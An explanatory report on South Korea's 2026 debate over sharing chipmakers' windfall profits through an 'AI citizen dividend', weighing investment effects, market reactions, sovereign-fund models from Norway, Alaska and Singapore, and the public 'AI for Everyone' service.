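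President Lee went further than any of them. He told The Economist that using part of the excess profits for a form of basic income could be "one of the very useful policy options", and that this might mean overhauling the tax system. In May he had insisted that the dividend concerned only tax revenue, so the interview suggests he was at least willing to consider asking companies for more.

The labour ministry postponed its forum on the solidarity wage and held it on 14 July under a new name, with a broader agenda on AI and society. A petition against redistributing chip profits had collected 5,634 signatures in its first two days.

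### Who already owns the chipmakers?

Shareholders already receive dividends. Even if all 4.2 million Samsung shareholders were Korean, they would make up only about one in twelve Koreans. Around 14 million Koreans own listed shares directly, and more than two thirds of the population do not.

Much of the gain to shareholders goes abroad. In 2025 foreign investors held about half of Samsung's ordinary shares and slightly more than half of SK hynix's. The National Pension Service, which invests the public pension fund, held 7 to 8 percent of each. The Lee family, which controls Samsung, and its affiliated companies held about a fifth of Samsung. So of every 100 won Samsung pays in dividends on its ordinary shares, roughly 50 go to foreigners, 20 to the family and its companies, 8 to the pension fund, and 22 to everyone else in Korea.

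The pension fund is the closest thing Koreans have to a common stake in the chipmakers, but it doesn't work like a dividend. A retiree's pension depends on past earnings and years of contributions, so it doesn't rise when Samsung has a good year. The fund's gains delay the date it runs out of money, which mostly helps younger contributors. People who never paid in, including some who did irregular work all their lives, get nothing from it. They are also unlikely to own shares or have a relative at SK hynix, so Kim Yong-beom's worry about who gains from the boom is most convincing in their case.

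### What do Koreans think?

The fullest poll on sharing the chip profits took place on 18 June 2026, when the polling firm Signal & Pulse questioned 800 adults by automated telephone call. Son Ga-young (2026), in *"반도체 초과이익, 하청 공유·공유부 기금 설치" 시민 60% 이상 동의*, reported the results for the news site Pressian, which had helped to plan it:

| Proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Return part of the excess profits to society | 57% | 40% |
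| Share them with subcontractors' workers | 61% | 35% |
| Put them in a common fund for all citizens | 66% | 30% |
| Recover excess profits from firms that had state support | 67% | 28% |

These majorities are probably somewhat inflated. The last question mentioned that European countries and the United States had done similar things, which makes agreement sound reasonable, and it drew ten points more support than the plainly worded first question. More surprisingly, support for the three specific proposals was roughly 60 to 80 percent among people over 40 but only in the thirties and forties among younger adults, who generally own less.

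The pollsters also asked who had created the profits. Forty percent said everyone together, 37 percent said the companies' investment and management, and 9 percent said taxpayers and public infrastructure. Only 3 percent said the skill of the workers, although Samsung's unions had just won very large bonuses.

The poll did not ask about Kim Yong-beom's dividend, and its closest question was about how to use the extra tax revenue. Fifty-eight percent preferred to invest it in future generations and in shared assets such as strategic industries, while 32 percent wanted to ease the cost of living now. Among people who placed themselves at the bottom of the economic scale, slightly more wanted help now.

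A larger survey, released on 3 December, covered what 2,067 people aged 15 to 69 expected from AI over the next ten years. According to IANS's *AI transition to benefit S. Korean economy* (2026), 65.7 percent expected the economy to grow, but only 41.1 percent thought their family's quality of life would improve, and 24.5 percent expected help for their household finances. The survey also found that 71.1 percent thought wider gaps in wealth and pay were likely. The science ministry and a state research institute ran the survey over a year, so some people answered before the bonuses and the dividend were in the news. We can't infer from the respondents' pessimism whether they would want a dividend. A researcher at the institute concluded that the country needed measures to make AI benefit wages and the employment safety net.

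## Would a dividend reduce investment and competitiveness?

Someone who thinks citizens deserve a share of the chip boom could still oppose a dividend, because it might leave Korea with fewer factories and less to share later. Korean critics often argued this in 2026. They were usually thinking of a new charge on the profits of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, so some of their warnings don't apply to Kim Yong-beom's dividend, which would come from tax the companies already owe.

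### The critics' case

A company builds a factory when it expects to earn enough to justify the risk. If the government takes some of the earnings, factories that were barely worth building are no longer worth it. In *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge*, Nam (2026) reported that an unnamed industry official said sharing excess profits could weaken companies' incentive to invest and their position against foreign rivals.

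President Lee was more worried about companies leaving. On 8 June he asked reporters to imagine that only Korea made companies share profits with the public. "Companies will flee Korea," he said, and foreign technology firms would avoid investing there (Yi, 2026, *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*). Herald Business reported his view that pressing companies to give back operating profit is in some ways like raising corporate tax. It may even be worse, because companies can plan for a known tax rate. Lee made this point too, calling corporate tax relatively predictable (*South Korea's President Urges Use of Chip Boom Tax Revenue*, 2026). He was speaking about profits, and treated the use of excess tax revenue as a separate matter.

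The Financial News editorial *In an era of hyper-competition, profits should be reinvested rather than distributed* (2026) calls an extra levy a double burden, since companies already pay corporate tax, and warns that rival countries are attracting chipmakers with subsidies. Those subsidies are generous. The United States offers a tax credit worth 35 percent of the cost of a new chip factory, compared with 20 percent in Korea. Taiwan lets its chipmakers subtract a quarter of certain research spending from their tax bills, and China set up a third state chip fund in 2024, worth 344 billion yuan. The double-burden argument is weaker, because the total tax matters more than the number of taxes. Two taxes of 20 and 10 percent on the same profit cost a company no more than a single tax of 30 percent.

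Other critics stressed how much money the industry needs. In the column *'Distribution at All Costs' Has No Future*, Kim Gyu-seong (2026) wrote that a single production line costs 50 trillion won and that chipmakers have to keep investing even in years when they lose money. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan told a business forum in July that Korea's share of world DRAM production, now more than 60 percent, will fall to the mid-to-high 50s at the current pace of factory building, Financial News reported. His forecast is a reason to build faster, but it isn't evidence of what a dividend would do, because he expected the decline without one.

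Yoon Dong-yeol, a business professor at Konkuk University, wanted the country to put money into skills and the industrial ecosystem rather than divide up this year's surplus (Jung, 2026, *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them?*). His objection is about the best use of the money, so it applies to Kim Yong-beom's dividend as much as to a levy.

### The market fall of 12 May

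Many people thought that investors had already delivered their verdict on the dividend. On 12 May, the day after Kim's post, the KOSPI moved as follows:

| | KOSPI | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 11 May | 7,822.24 | |
| Opening on 12 May | 7,953.41 | +1.7% |
| High in early trading | 7,999.67 | +2.3% |
| Low, after a downturn at about 10 a.m. | 7,421.71 | −5.1% |
| 1:30 p.m. | 7,632.12 | −2.4% |
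| Close | 7,643.15 | −2.3% |

Bloomberg Tax wrote that the post fuelled sharp market swings as investors struggled to work out what Kim was proposing, and that the market recovered some of its losses after he explained that he meant excess tax revenue. Some investors had taken the post as a sign of extra taxes on chipmakers, according to Kang's summary, *Bloomberg Says Kospi Whipsawed by ‘AI Citizen Dividend’ Remarks*.

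The Asia Business Daily doubted this explanation because of the timing. Kim had published the post late the night before, and the next morning the index rose to within a point of 8,000 while both chipmakers' shares hit record highs. (The same newspaper had also published *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal*, which said that the fall came immediately after the post. That is wrong by a whole night.)

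The delay is good evidence against the simplest version of Bloomberg's story, in which investors read the post and sold. But foreign investors did much of the selling, and few of them read a Korean official's Facebook posts at midnight. They may have learned of the dividend from English headlines the next morning. Settling the question would require knowing, to the minute, when the first headline appeared and when Kim's clarification reached traders.

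The Asia Business Daily also said that losses widened in the afternoon, after the clarification. This seems mistaken, because *KOSPI Falls to as Low as 7,421, Trades Around 7,630* (Lim, 2026) put the index at 7,632 at 1:30 p.m., and it closed slightly above that level.

A better test is whether chipmakers' shares fell the most, as they should have if investors feared a tax on chipmakers. Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15* (2026) shows that Samsung lost 2.28 percent and SK hynix 2.39 percent, almost exactly as much as the index. Brokerages lost 6.25 percent and construction companies 5 percent, though nobody had suggested taxing their profits.

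Share prices reacted differently in Italy, where the government announced a 40 percent windfall tax on banks on the evening of 7 August 2023. The next day Intesa Sanpaolo, the country's largest bank, fell by almost 9 percent and UniCredit by about 6 percent, while the main Italian index fell by about 2 percent. Fear of the tax drove bank shares down much further than the wider market, a pattern that closing prices in Seoul don't show.

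Analysts in Seoul had other explanations for the fall. The KOSPI had gained 18.5 percent since the start of May, and SK hynix 46 percent. Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities thought the market had become too concentrated in chip shares and that investors were taking profits, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Falls 2.3% to 7,643 After Nearly Touching 8,000*. *KOSPI Ends Lower After Briefly Hitting 7,999* (Seo, 2026) reports that Yang Ji-hwan of Daishin Securities pointed to stalled talks between the United States and Iran and to rising bond yields. Foreign investors had been selling heavily since 7 May, four days before the post.

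Large swings were also common in 2026, so a 5 percent fall doesn't need an unusual cause. A week later, on 19 May, the index fell by as much as 4.98 percent during the day, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Swings Wildly on Foreign Investors' 4 Trillion Won Sell-Off* (2026). On 2 June it reached a record high and then dropped by up to 3.2 percent, which Business Recorder's *South Korean shares pull back from record high on profit-taking* (2026) attributed to the Iran war and inflation. On 20 November it lost 5.21 percent amid doubts about the returns on AI investment, Lee Hyo-jin (2026) reported in *KOSPI rout fuels calls for bolder stabilization measures*.

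Kim's post may well have deepened the fall on 12 May, since investors were nervous and the wording was alarming, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Any damage was also brief. The KOSPI closed at a record 7,844 the next day, according to Trading Economics' *South Korean Shares Pull Back From 8,000* (2026). That was above its level before the post.

Even if the post had caused the whole fall, we would learn little from it about how a tax would affect investment in factories. A share price reflects the profits that shareholders expect to keep, so a tax that takes 10 percent of those profits should lower the price whether or not the company changes its investment plans.

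### A factory that might lose money

Kim Yong-hun (2026) reports in *'Share semiconductor profits vs. reinvest them'* that critics asked why companies should share their profits when nobody shares their losses.

Suppose a factory costs 100. If the market is strong, it returns 180, and if the market is weak, it returns 60. Both are equally likely. The company therefore gains 80 or loses 40, which makes an expected gain of 20. Now compare four policies, leaving out the ordinary corporate tax because it would be the same in each case:

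| Policy | Strong market | Weak market | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | +80 | −40 | 20 |
| State takes half of any gain | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| State takes half of any gain and refunds half of any loss | +40 | −20 | 10 |
| State spends existing tax revenue differently | +80 | −40 | 20 |

A levy that takes half of a company's gain in good times can wipe out all of its expected gain, not just half, because the company still bears all of its losses. This matters a lot for memory chips, where companies lost money as recently as 2023.

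Korea's existing corporate tax falls between the second and third policies. A large company that makes a loss gets no refund, but it can carry the loss forward for up to 15 years and use it to offset as much as 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. SK hynix could therefore deduct its 2023 losses from its profits in the recovery. A windfall tax that ignored past losses would remove that protection.

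Kim's dividend is the fourth policy, so the expected gain stays at 20. Shareholders have no reason to care whether the government spends the company's tax on pensions or on roads. (They might care if the money would otherwise have gone to chip subsidies.)

### Can a tax on economic rent leave investment alone?

Under the third policy, the expected gain falls to 10 but is still positive. Whether the company builds the factory depends on what else its shareholders could do with the money.

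Suppose the company could earn an expected 15 by investing the same 100 elsewhere at similar risk. Without a levy, the factory is worth building because its expected gain is 20. The first 15 is the normal return, which the company needs to go ahead, and the remaining 5 is economic rent. With the levy, the expected gain falls to 10, so the company invests elsewhere. The refund for losses does not prevent this, because the state still taxes the normal return.

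In 1948 the economist E. Cary Brown worked out that the state could avoid this by paying half of the construction cost at the start and then taking half of whatever comes in. The company now puts up 50 and gets back 90 or 30, an average of 60. Its expected gain of 10 is a 20 percent return, the same as without the tax. It needs only 7.5 on a stake of that size, so it still builds. The state is now a partner in the project and expects the same return on its own 50.

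Norway taxes its oil industry in roughly this way. The rate on profits is 78 percent, but companies can deduct most of their investment immediately, and the state refunds much of the tax value of a loss. Oil companies still invested more than 200 billion kroner there in both 2023 and 2024, although a temporary tax break from 2020 had encouraged some of that spending. This is strong evidence that a high tax on profits doesn't have to stop investment.

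But chip factories, unlike Norwegian oil fields, can be built in other countries. If the same factory offers an expected gain of 20 in Texas and the Korean state would take half, the company may prefer Texas even though the Korean factory would still be profitable. Korea can safely tax only the part of the rent that depends on being in Korea, for instance because the engineers and suppliers are there. Nobody knows how large that part is, but it is probably considerable, since Samsung and SK hynix have kept most of their memory production in Korea despite big American subsidies.

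The companies already have reasons to build abroad that are unrelated to a dividend. SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won said in July, amid a severe memory shortage, that chip factories should also be built in the United States, according to Financial News' *Chey Tae-won* (2026). Washington has also threatened tariffs.

Chey, the head of SK Group, has given one of the best reasons to think that much of the 2026 profit is rent. Asia Business Daily's *Choi Tae-won* quotes him: "No one expected to make this much money." In the same interview, he called memory prices abnormal and said that companies should expand supply even if their margins fall. If he wants companies to build even at lower margins, a moderate tax is unlikely to make new factories worthless.

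Still, a gain that nobody expected may have been needed to justify the investment. The factory owner in the example may have thought a strong market no more likely than a weak one, but would never have built the factory without the chance of an 80 gain. If the government took all 80 after the boom, treating it as a lucky accident, it would be taking part of the original reason to invest.

### What if the factory already exists?

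A tax on profits from a finished factory looks harmless because the company will keep making chips as long as each one earns more than it costs to produce. This tempts governments to impose windfall taxes, which raise money immediately and can't reduce investment that has already happened.

The levy does its harm when the company decides whether to build its next factory, because the company now knows the government might impose another. Suppose it thinks there is a one in four chance that a future boom will bring another levy of half the gain, with no relief for losses. Its expected gain falls from 20 to 15, which is exactly the normal return its shareholders want. If the company thought a levy any more likely, it would not build the factory.

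Promising that the tax is a one-off helps only if companies believe it, and the next government will also be tempted to impose one. A permanent rule with a known rate and proper relief for losses could do less damage than a smaller surprise tax. Lee's remark about predictability is consistent with this.

Kim's dividend could raise this fear indirectly. If voters got used to an annual payment, a government in a slump might look for new taxes to keep it going. A rule limiting payments to years with extra revenue would keep this risk small.

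### What happened after earlier windfall taxes?

In 1980 the United States introduced a windfall profit tax on crude oil while lifting price controls. The tax took between 30 and 70 percent of the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price set by law, so despite its name it was not a tax on profit. At a selling price of 30 dollars and a base price of 15 dollars, a producer paying the top rate owed 10.50 dollars per barrel, which gave it less reason to pump more.

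The Congressional Research Service, which does research for American lawmakers, estimated in 2006 that the tax had reduced domestic oil production by 1.2 to 8 percent from 1980 to 1988. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how strongly producers respond to price. In *Taxes and US Oil Production* (2018), the economist Nirupama Rao measured that response with records from individual oil wells in California. The tax treated different kinds of oil differently, so Rao could compare wells that faced different after-tax prices in the same market. Rao found that a 10 percent drop in the after-tax price reduced output by 3 to 4 percent.

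So the tax reduced production, though not disastrously. It also raised only about $80 billion before its repeal in 1988, against a forecast of $393 billion, largely because oil prices collapsed. A Korean tax on each memory chip sold above some price would have similar faults. The results are less relevant to a tax on profits, and irrelevant to how existing revenue should be spent.

The European Union came closer to taxing profits in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices. Oil, gas and coal companies had to pay at least 33 percent of the portion of their taxable profits that exceeded their 2018 to 2021 average by more than 20 percent. The EU also capped the revenue of many electricity producers, including wind and solar farms, at 180 euros per megawatt-hour from December 2022 to June 2023.

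ExxonMobil sued, arguing that the levy would discourage investment, and expected it to cost at least 2 billion dollars. It is hard to tell whether investment suffered. Investors approved no large offshore wind farm in Europe in 2022, and the industry group WindEurope partly blamed government intervention in the market. But costs and interest rates were also rising, and most of the year had passed before the cap took effect. In 2023 investors approved a record 30 billion euros of offshore wind projects. Comparing investment before and after the cap can't isolate its effect, and because all of Europe had an energy crisis, there was no good unaffected group to compare with.

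The European formula would be harsh for a chipmaker. SK hynix made operating profits of about 7, 23 and 47 trillion won in 2022, 2024 and 2025, and lost almost 8 trillion in 2023. The average is about 17 trillion, so everything above 21 trillion would count as excess. The company would owe about 76 trillion on top of its ordinary tax if it made the 250 trillion won it expected in 2026. (This uses operating profit as a rough substitute for taxable profit.) The 2023 loss would increase the bill by lowering the average. The formula may have suited energy companies in a single emergency, but it suits chipmakers poorly because they rely on profits from good years to cover losses in bad ones.

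### Evidence from ordinary corporate taxes

Studies of corporate tax have better comparison groups. In 2017 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. Some companies gained much more than others. *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (2024), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, used tax records to compare them. It found that companies with an average-sized tax change increased their domestic investment by about 20 percent compared with companies whose taxes didn't change.

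In Korea, a 2014 reform changed which companies counted as small, and shareholders in the newly included companies paid a lower tax when they sold their shares at a profit. In *Capital Gains Taxes and Real Corporate Investment* (2022), Terry Moon compared these companies with similar ones just outside the new limits. Investment rose by about 40 percent more in the companies whose shareholders got the tax cut, and the effect was larger in companies that seemed short of cash.

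Both studies support the critics' general claim that taxing the returns to investment reduces investment, but neither sample consisted of companies much like Samsung. Moon's companies were far smaller, and Zwick and James Mahon found in an earlier American study that small firms responded almost twice as strongly to investment tax breaks as large ones. A new levy would probably reduce the chipmakers' investment, but by less than Moon's results suggest.

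### Do the chipmakers need the cash?

Critics such as Kim Gyu-seong argue that money given to the public is money the companies can't invest in new factories. But the companies had plenty of money in 2026. In August, SK hynix announced that it would buy back and cancel 40 trillion won of its own shares (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI plunges more than 3% as Samsung, SK hynix shares tumble*), which is four fifths of the cost of one of the production lines Kim Gyu-seong cites. A company that lacked the money for good projects would not do this.

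Jeong Jong-o reported that the economist Jung Seung-il used this abundance to argue that chipmakers don't need their tax credits during the boom. He is only partly right, because even a rich company compares a factory's cost with its expected earnings, and a 20 percent credit makes a factory that might not be profitable more attractive. Suspending the credit would do the least harm where companies would build the factories anyway.

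The need for cash is more serious over a whole cycle. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won, yet it spent about 48 trillion on new facilities and equipment, helped by a loan of 20 trillion from its own display subsidiary. SK hynix had fewer reserves and cut its investment by more than half. Profits from a boom can therefore pay for factories in a slump, when banks and investors are less willing to help. (SK hynix still took the lead in high-bandwidth memory, so more spending doesn't guarantee better results.)

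Nam also reports that the Samsung and SK groups pledged a combined 4,755 trillion won for chips and AI infrastructure. Even if the two chipmakers earned the 638 trillion won of operating profit that the government expected for 2026 every year, they would need more than seven years to earn that much, before paying any tax, bonuses or dividends. If the groups intend to keep the pledge, they can spare less than their current profits suggest. But much of it may have been meant to please the government, in which case it is a poor guide to how much investment a levy would prevent.

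### The government can spend the money only once

A dividend funded from existing taxes would still have a cost, because a trillion won paid to households can't also repay debt, build a power line or train engineers. This is the critics' best remaining argument, and Kim Yong-beom's clarification doesn't address it.

Kim Gyu-seong wants to put a large part of the surplus towards the national debt, as a reserve for bad times. The law already favours debt repayment. *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall* explains that surplus funds from excess tax revenue must first settle grants to local governments and schools, and then go towards repaying public funds and government bonds. The grants take about two fifths of most national taxes, so the sum a government could freely pay out is much smaller than the headline surplus.

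A dividend of 10 trillion won would give each of 51 million people about 196,000 won. Using the same money to repay debt at 3 percent interest would save the government 300 billion won a year, or just under 6,000 won per person. The return would be modest but dependable, and the government would have more room to borrow in the next slump.

President Lee said in June that he preferred investment to debt repayment. He wanted to fund projects that the country needs but that private companies can't carry out alone. This sensible condition rules out a lot of spending that supporters of industry might like. Giving another 10 trillion won to a chipmaker that is buying back its own shares would probably add little investment. The same sum might achieve far more in electricity networks or basic research, where a private investor would keep only a small part of the benefit.

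Moon Ho-jin (2026), in *Surplus tax revenue should seed Korea's next growth engines*, also opposes cash payments, citing the example of Mongolia, which paid cash to its citizens during a mining boom and came close to default after mineral prices fell. Mongolia's experience is a good reason not to promise payments before the revenue arrives, but a weaker argument against sharing money the government has already collected.

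Public investment can do less good than a dividend, because governments sometimes spend money on projects that go unused, such as airports. Critics who want to invest the money need to name projects that would do more good than paying each person 196,000 won. Supporters need to make the same comparison, even if they can show that Samsung would build its factories with or without a dividend.

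## Should the money go out as cash, be saved in a fund or pay for services?

If the Korean government decides to share part of its chip revenue with the public, rather than spend it on debt or power lines, it still has to choose how. It could send people money straight away, invest it and share the returns, or provide a service they would otherwise have to buy. Norway, Alaska and Singapore have made similar choices for decades. Of the three, only Alaska sends everyone a yearly cheque.

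### Norway saves the oil money and spends the returns

Kim Yong-beom's example was Norway. Its government puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund, which invests the money abroad in shares, bonds and property. Each year the government withdraws money from the fund to cover the part of the budget that ordinary taxes don't. Under a guideline from 2001, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation.

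If a fund of 100 kroner earns 3 kroner a year on top of inflation, the government can spend those 3 kroner every year and the fund will keep its value. Norway's spending guideline at first assumed a return of 4 percent. Its governments rarely used more than 3 percent, according to The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016), and Norway lowered the guideline to 3 percent in 2017. A government can take more from the fund in a recession, as Norway did during the pandemic, and should take less in good years.

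In October 2026 Norway's government proposed withdrawing 608.4 billion kroner (about 64 billion dollars) from its wealth fund in 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026). Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku* puts the fund at almost 23 trillion kroner, or 4 million per resident, so the withdrawal would be about 2.7 percent of the fund. That is more than 100,000 kroner per person, but the money goes into the general budget, which pays for hospitals, schools and pensions, instead of being handed out as cash.

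Saving the money also has risks. Norway's fund lost 0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because its bonds fell in value (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026)). In August its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, warned that it could shrink sharply (Hartung's *Chok i Norge* (2026)). If the fund lost a third of its value, the 3 percent that Norway's guideline allows it to spend would also fall by a third, and the country would have to cut spending, raise taxes or break the guideline.

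### Alaska's yearly cheque

Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income. The resulting fund held more than 80 billion dollars in 2025. Since 1982 the state has used some of the fund's investment earnings to pay nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend. Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced the dividend, hoped that people who received it would stop politicians from wasting the fund.

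For a long time, a formula in Alaska's state law set the dividend at roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the payment, which left each Alaskan with $1,022. A state senator sued. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not bind the legislature, which has to approve the money every year.

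In 2018 the legislature also began using the fund for the ordinary budget. It can now withdraw 5 percent of the fund's value, averaged over several years, and politicians argue over how to divide this between dividends and public services. Mike Dunleavy became governor that year after promising full dividends. In 2019 he tried to cut 130 million dollars from the state university, and opponents began a campaign to remove him. The dividend fell from 3,284 dollars in 2022 to 1,000 in 2025, when Dunleavy had wanted nearly 4,000. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 payment was the smallest ever.

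Hammond was right that the cheque would be popular, and the fund has survived. But the fight over the size of the cheque has dominated Alaskan politics for ten years. A Korean government that started a yearly payment should expect voters to treat any cut as a loss, even if the original payment was generous.

Critics of cash payments often worry that people will stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before Alaska's dividend began. The share of people with jobs did not fall, while the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people did work less, but that Alaskans created jobs for others by spending their dividends locally. This is good evidence that a payment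 of one or two thousand dollars a year doesn't cause a large fall in employment, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

### Singapore spends up to half of its returns

Singapore, which has no oil, built its reserves largely from decades of budget surpluses and state land sales. Three public bodies invest the reserves: the fund manager GIC, the investment company Temasek and the central bank.

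The constitution lets the government spend up to half of the long-term return, after inflation, that it expects on most of these assets. The rest stays invested. A smaller part of the reserves follows a similar rule based on actual income. Because the main rule uses an expected return, one bad year in the markets doesn't sharply reduce the money available for the budget. In the 2025 financial year, investment returns were due to provide about 27 billion Singapore dollars, around a fifth of government spending. The government needs the president's consent to use more than the rule allows.

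Singapore also hands out cash occasionally. After a surplus of almost 10 billion Singapore dollars, it announced in 2018 that every adult citizen would get a one-off payment of 100 to 300 dollars, with the most going to people on low incomes. The payments cost about 700 million, while 5 billion went into a fund for new railway lines. Because the payment was small and made only once, Singapore avoided Alaska's problem of people treating the money as an annual entitlement, but it was also too small to make a big difference to anyone's life.

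### How good is the comparison with Norway?

Norway's state owned the oil from the start, and it still holds direct stakes in many fields and two thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. Korea only taxes its chipmakers, which limits how much it can claim, but it can save that tax revenue as easily as Norway saves its oil income.

A bigger difference is that Norway is using up its oil. Each barrel it sells leaves one fewer for the next generation, so saving the proceeds replaces an asset under the sea with one in the stock market. Making chips doesn't use up a comparable resource. The profits depend on Samsung and SK hynix continuing to invest, and could last for decades or stop in two years.

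Korea therefore has no lost asset to replace. Its best reason to save is that tax receipts could fall steeply in the next slump, as they did in 2023. For that, it needs a reserve the government can spend within a few years, whereas Norway's rule is meant to make a fund last forever. A Korean reserve should also avoid Korean chip shares, which would lose value just when tax revenue fell.

Debt is another problem for a fund. Norway set up its fund in 1990 but deposited nothing until 1996 because the budget had no surplus before then. The Korean government ran a deficit in the first nine months of 2026 despite the boom, so by Norway's original standard it had nothing to deposit yet.

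A government that saves while it runs a deficit is in effect borrowing to invest. If it borrows 100 trillion won at 3 percent and the fund earns 5 percent, it gains 2 trillion won a year. If the fund's investments then fall by a fifth, it loses 20 trillion won and still owes the full 100 trillion. Singapore has large debts too, but it owns far more than it owes. Kim was right to admire Norway for agreeing on a rule, but Korea needs a different one.

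### How much would each person get?

If 201.5 trillion won, a figure from the plans for the Future Fund, were divided equally among South Korea's 51 million people, each would get about 3.95 million won, though nobody plans to do this.

| Use of the money | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything once | 201.5 trillion won | about 4 million won |
| Pay out 3 percent a year, Norway's rate | 6.0 trillion won a year | about 119,000 won a year |
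| Pay out 5 percent a year, Alaska's rate | 10.1 trillion won a year | about 198,000 won a year |

If the fund paid out 3 percent a year, each person would get just under 10,000 won a month, about the price of a cheap lunch in Seoul. It would take 33 years for these payments to add up to the 4 million won that people could have received in cash at the start. If the fund had earned 3 percent a year above inflation, it would still exist after that, and people born in the meantime would get a share.

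But anyone who received 4 million won in cash could invest it, earn the same return, and have the money available in an emergency. Someone who used it to pay down credit card debt at 15 percent would save 600,000 won a year in interest, five times the fund's payment. So a fund isn't obviously better for the public than cash. Its advantages are that it includes future citizens and helps people who would otherwise spend everything at once.

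### Cash, and what critics say about it

The main attraction of cash is its simplicity. Nobody has to prove they are poor enough or write a business plan, and the government doesn't need to guess what people lack. Korea also knows how to do it. In 2025 President Lee's government gave almost everyone at least 150,000 won in coupons to spend at local shops, mostly through cards they already had.

Equal payments also help poor people most relative to their income. Four million won is about a year's worth of the full basic pension, which pays some 350,000 won a month, but it is a small addition for a chip engineer with a bonus of several hundred million won.

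Critics reply that handing out so much money would raise prices. KDI estimated that when the government gave households about 14 trillion won in May 2020, card sales rose by 26 to 36 percent of that amount. People saved the rest or used it for things they would have bought anyway. If they did the same with 201.5 trillion won, they would spend an additional 50 to 70 trillion, around 2 percent of the country's annual output. That much extra demand in the middle of a boom could well push prices up, although people may save more of a larger sum, and the pandemic was an unusual time for spending.

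At 3 percent a year, the total would be 6 trillion won, less than half of the 2020 payment, and the effect on prices would be slight. Critics could reasonably object that 119,000 won per person is too little to matter. The concern about rising prices is also reasonable, but it applies to a larger payment.

Another criticism is that cash turns citizens into consumers who live off the AI economy without taking part in it. Kim Yong-beom made a similar point in July 2026, two months after his post on the dividend. "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce," he wrote, as Bahk (2026) reported in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*. He compared providing access to computing with putting a fishing rod in everyone's hands.

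What people produce with help depends more on what they need than on whether it comes as cash or services. They can use cash to buy a laptop, take a course or live for a month while they look for a better job, and they can use a free chatbot to write birthday poems. A woman who already has the skills to open a bakery probably needs an oven more than an AI model.

Services have an advantage when needs are very unequal. A family with a severely disabled child might face care costs of 20 million won a year, and an equal dividend of 4 million won per person wouldn't cover them for long. If the government pooled the same money, it could pay for care for every such family. But services need steady funding. A government can build a clinic with one good year's revenue, but it then has to pay nurses and carers every year, including after a slump in memory prices.

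### Is access to AI a kind of dividend?

The service Kim had in mind was access to AI, which he argued in the same July post "should now be regarded as a basic right" because AI will increasingly shape people's chances in education and work. The government plans to provide it through "AI for Everyone", the national service due to open in mid-December. Economists call this a benefit in kind, because people get the service itself instead of money to buy it.

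The science ministry announced the project in July to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the digital divide (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*). Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao each run their own version. Each version must offer a general chatbot and an "agent" that finds public services, checks whether users qualify and applies on their behalf. These core functions must be free and without usage limits, but the companies may charge for special features or show advertisements, officials said (Ahn, 2026, *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*).

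The government estimates that about 23 million people in Korea already use generative AI, many of them free of charge. Those who pay nothing gain only as much as the new public service improves on what they have now. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet on 1 December that the technology would be almost 90 percent as good as some paid foreign services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). The next day he said its quality was on a par with that of global companies' services, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). In September, a Kakao executive had said that it might be hard to beat the American companies on performance alone.

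People who don't use AI have more to gain, if they can be persuaded to try it. SK Telecom plans to let them use the service by phone call or text message, which would help older people who struggle with apps. The agent could be the most valuable part of the service. Koreans have to apply for the basic pension, and a retiree who learns from the agent that she qualifies could gain far more than a dividend of 119,000 won.

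### What free AI costs

The government is lending the three teams up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026. It budgeted 250 billion won for 2027. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said in September that about 170 billion would rent some 2,000 B200s, 30 billion would go directly to the three teams, and 50 billion would pay for more agents. Parliament passed the budget on 2 December and kept the ministry's total for AI at 9.4 trillion won, Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

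The best argument for providing AI in kind is that 250 billion won divided among 51 million people is about 4,900 won each, the price of a coffee. That much cash would make almost no difference to anyone, but a paid AI subscription costs more than that every week. The service is cheap partly because many people won't use it, and most who do will ask only a few questions a day.

That also makes the cost hard to predict. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, worked out how many people 256 B200s could serve:

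1. One chip running a medium-sized model produces about 10,000 tokens per second.
2. A user needs about 50 tokens per second for a comfortable reply, so one chip serves 200 people at once and 256 chips serve about 51,000.
3. If each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens per answer, they use the service for 40 seconds a day.
4. If demand at the busiest time is six times the average, the chips can handle 18.4 million people a day.

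Nam points out that this assumes light models and short, simple questions. Some Korean models are several times larger than the one in the example, so each chip would serve far fewer people.

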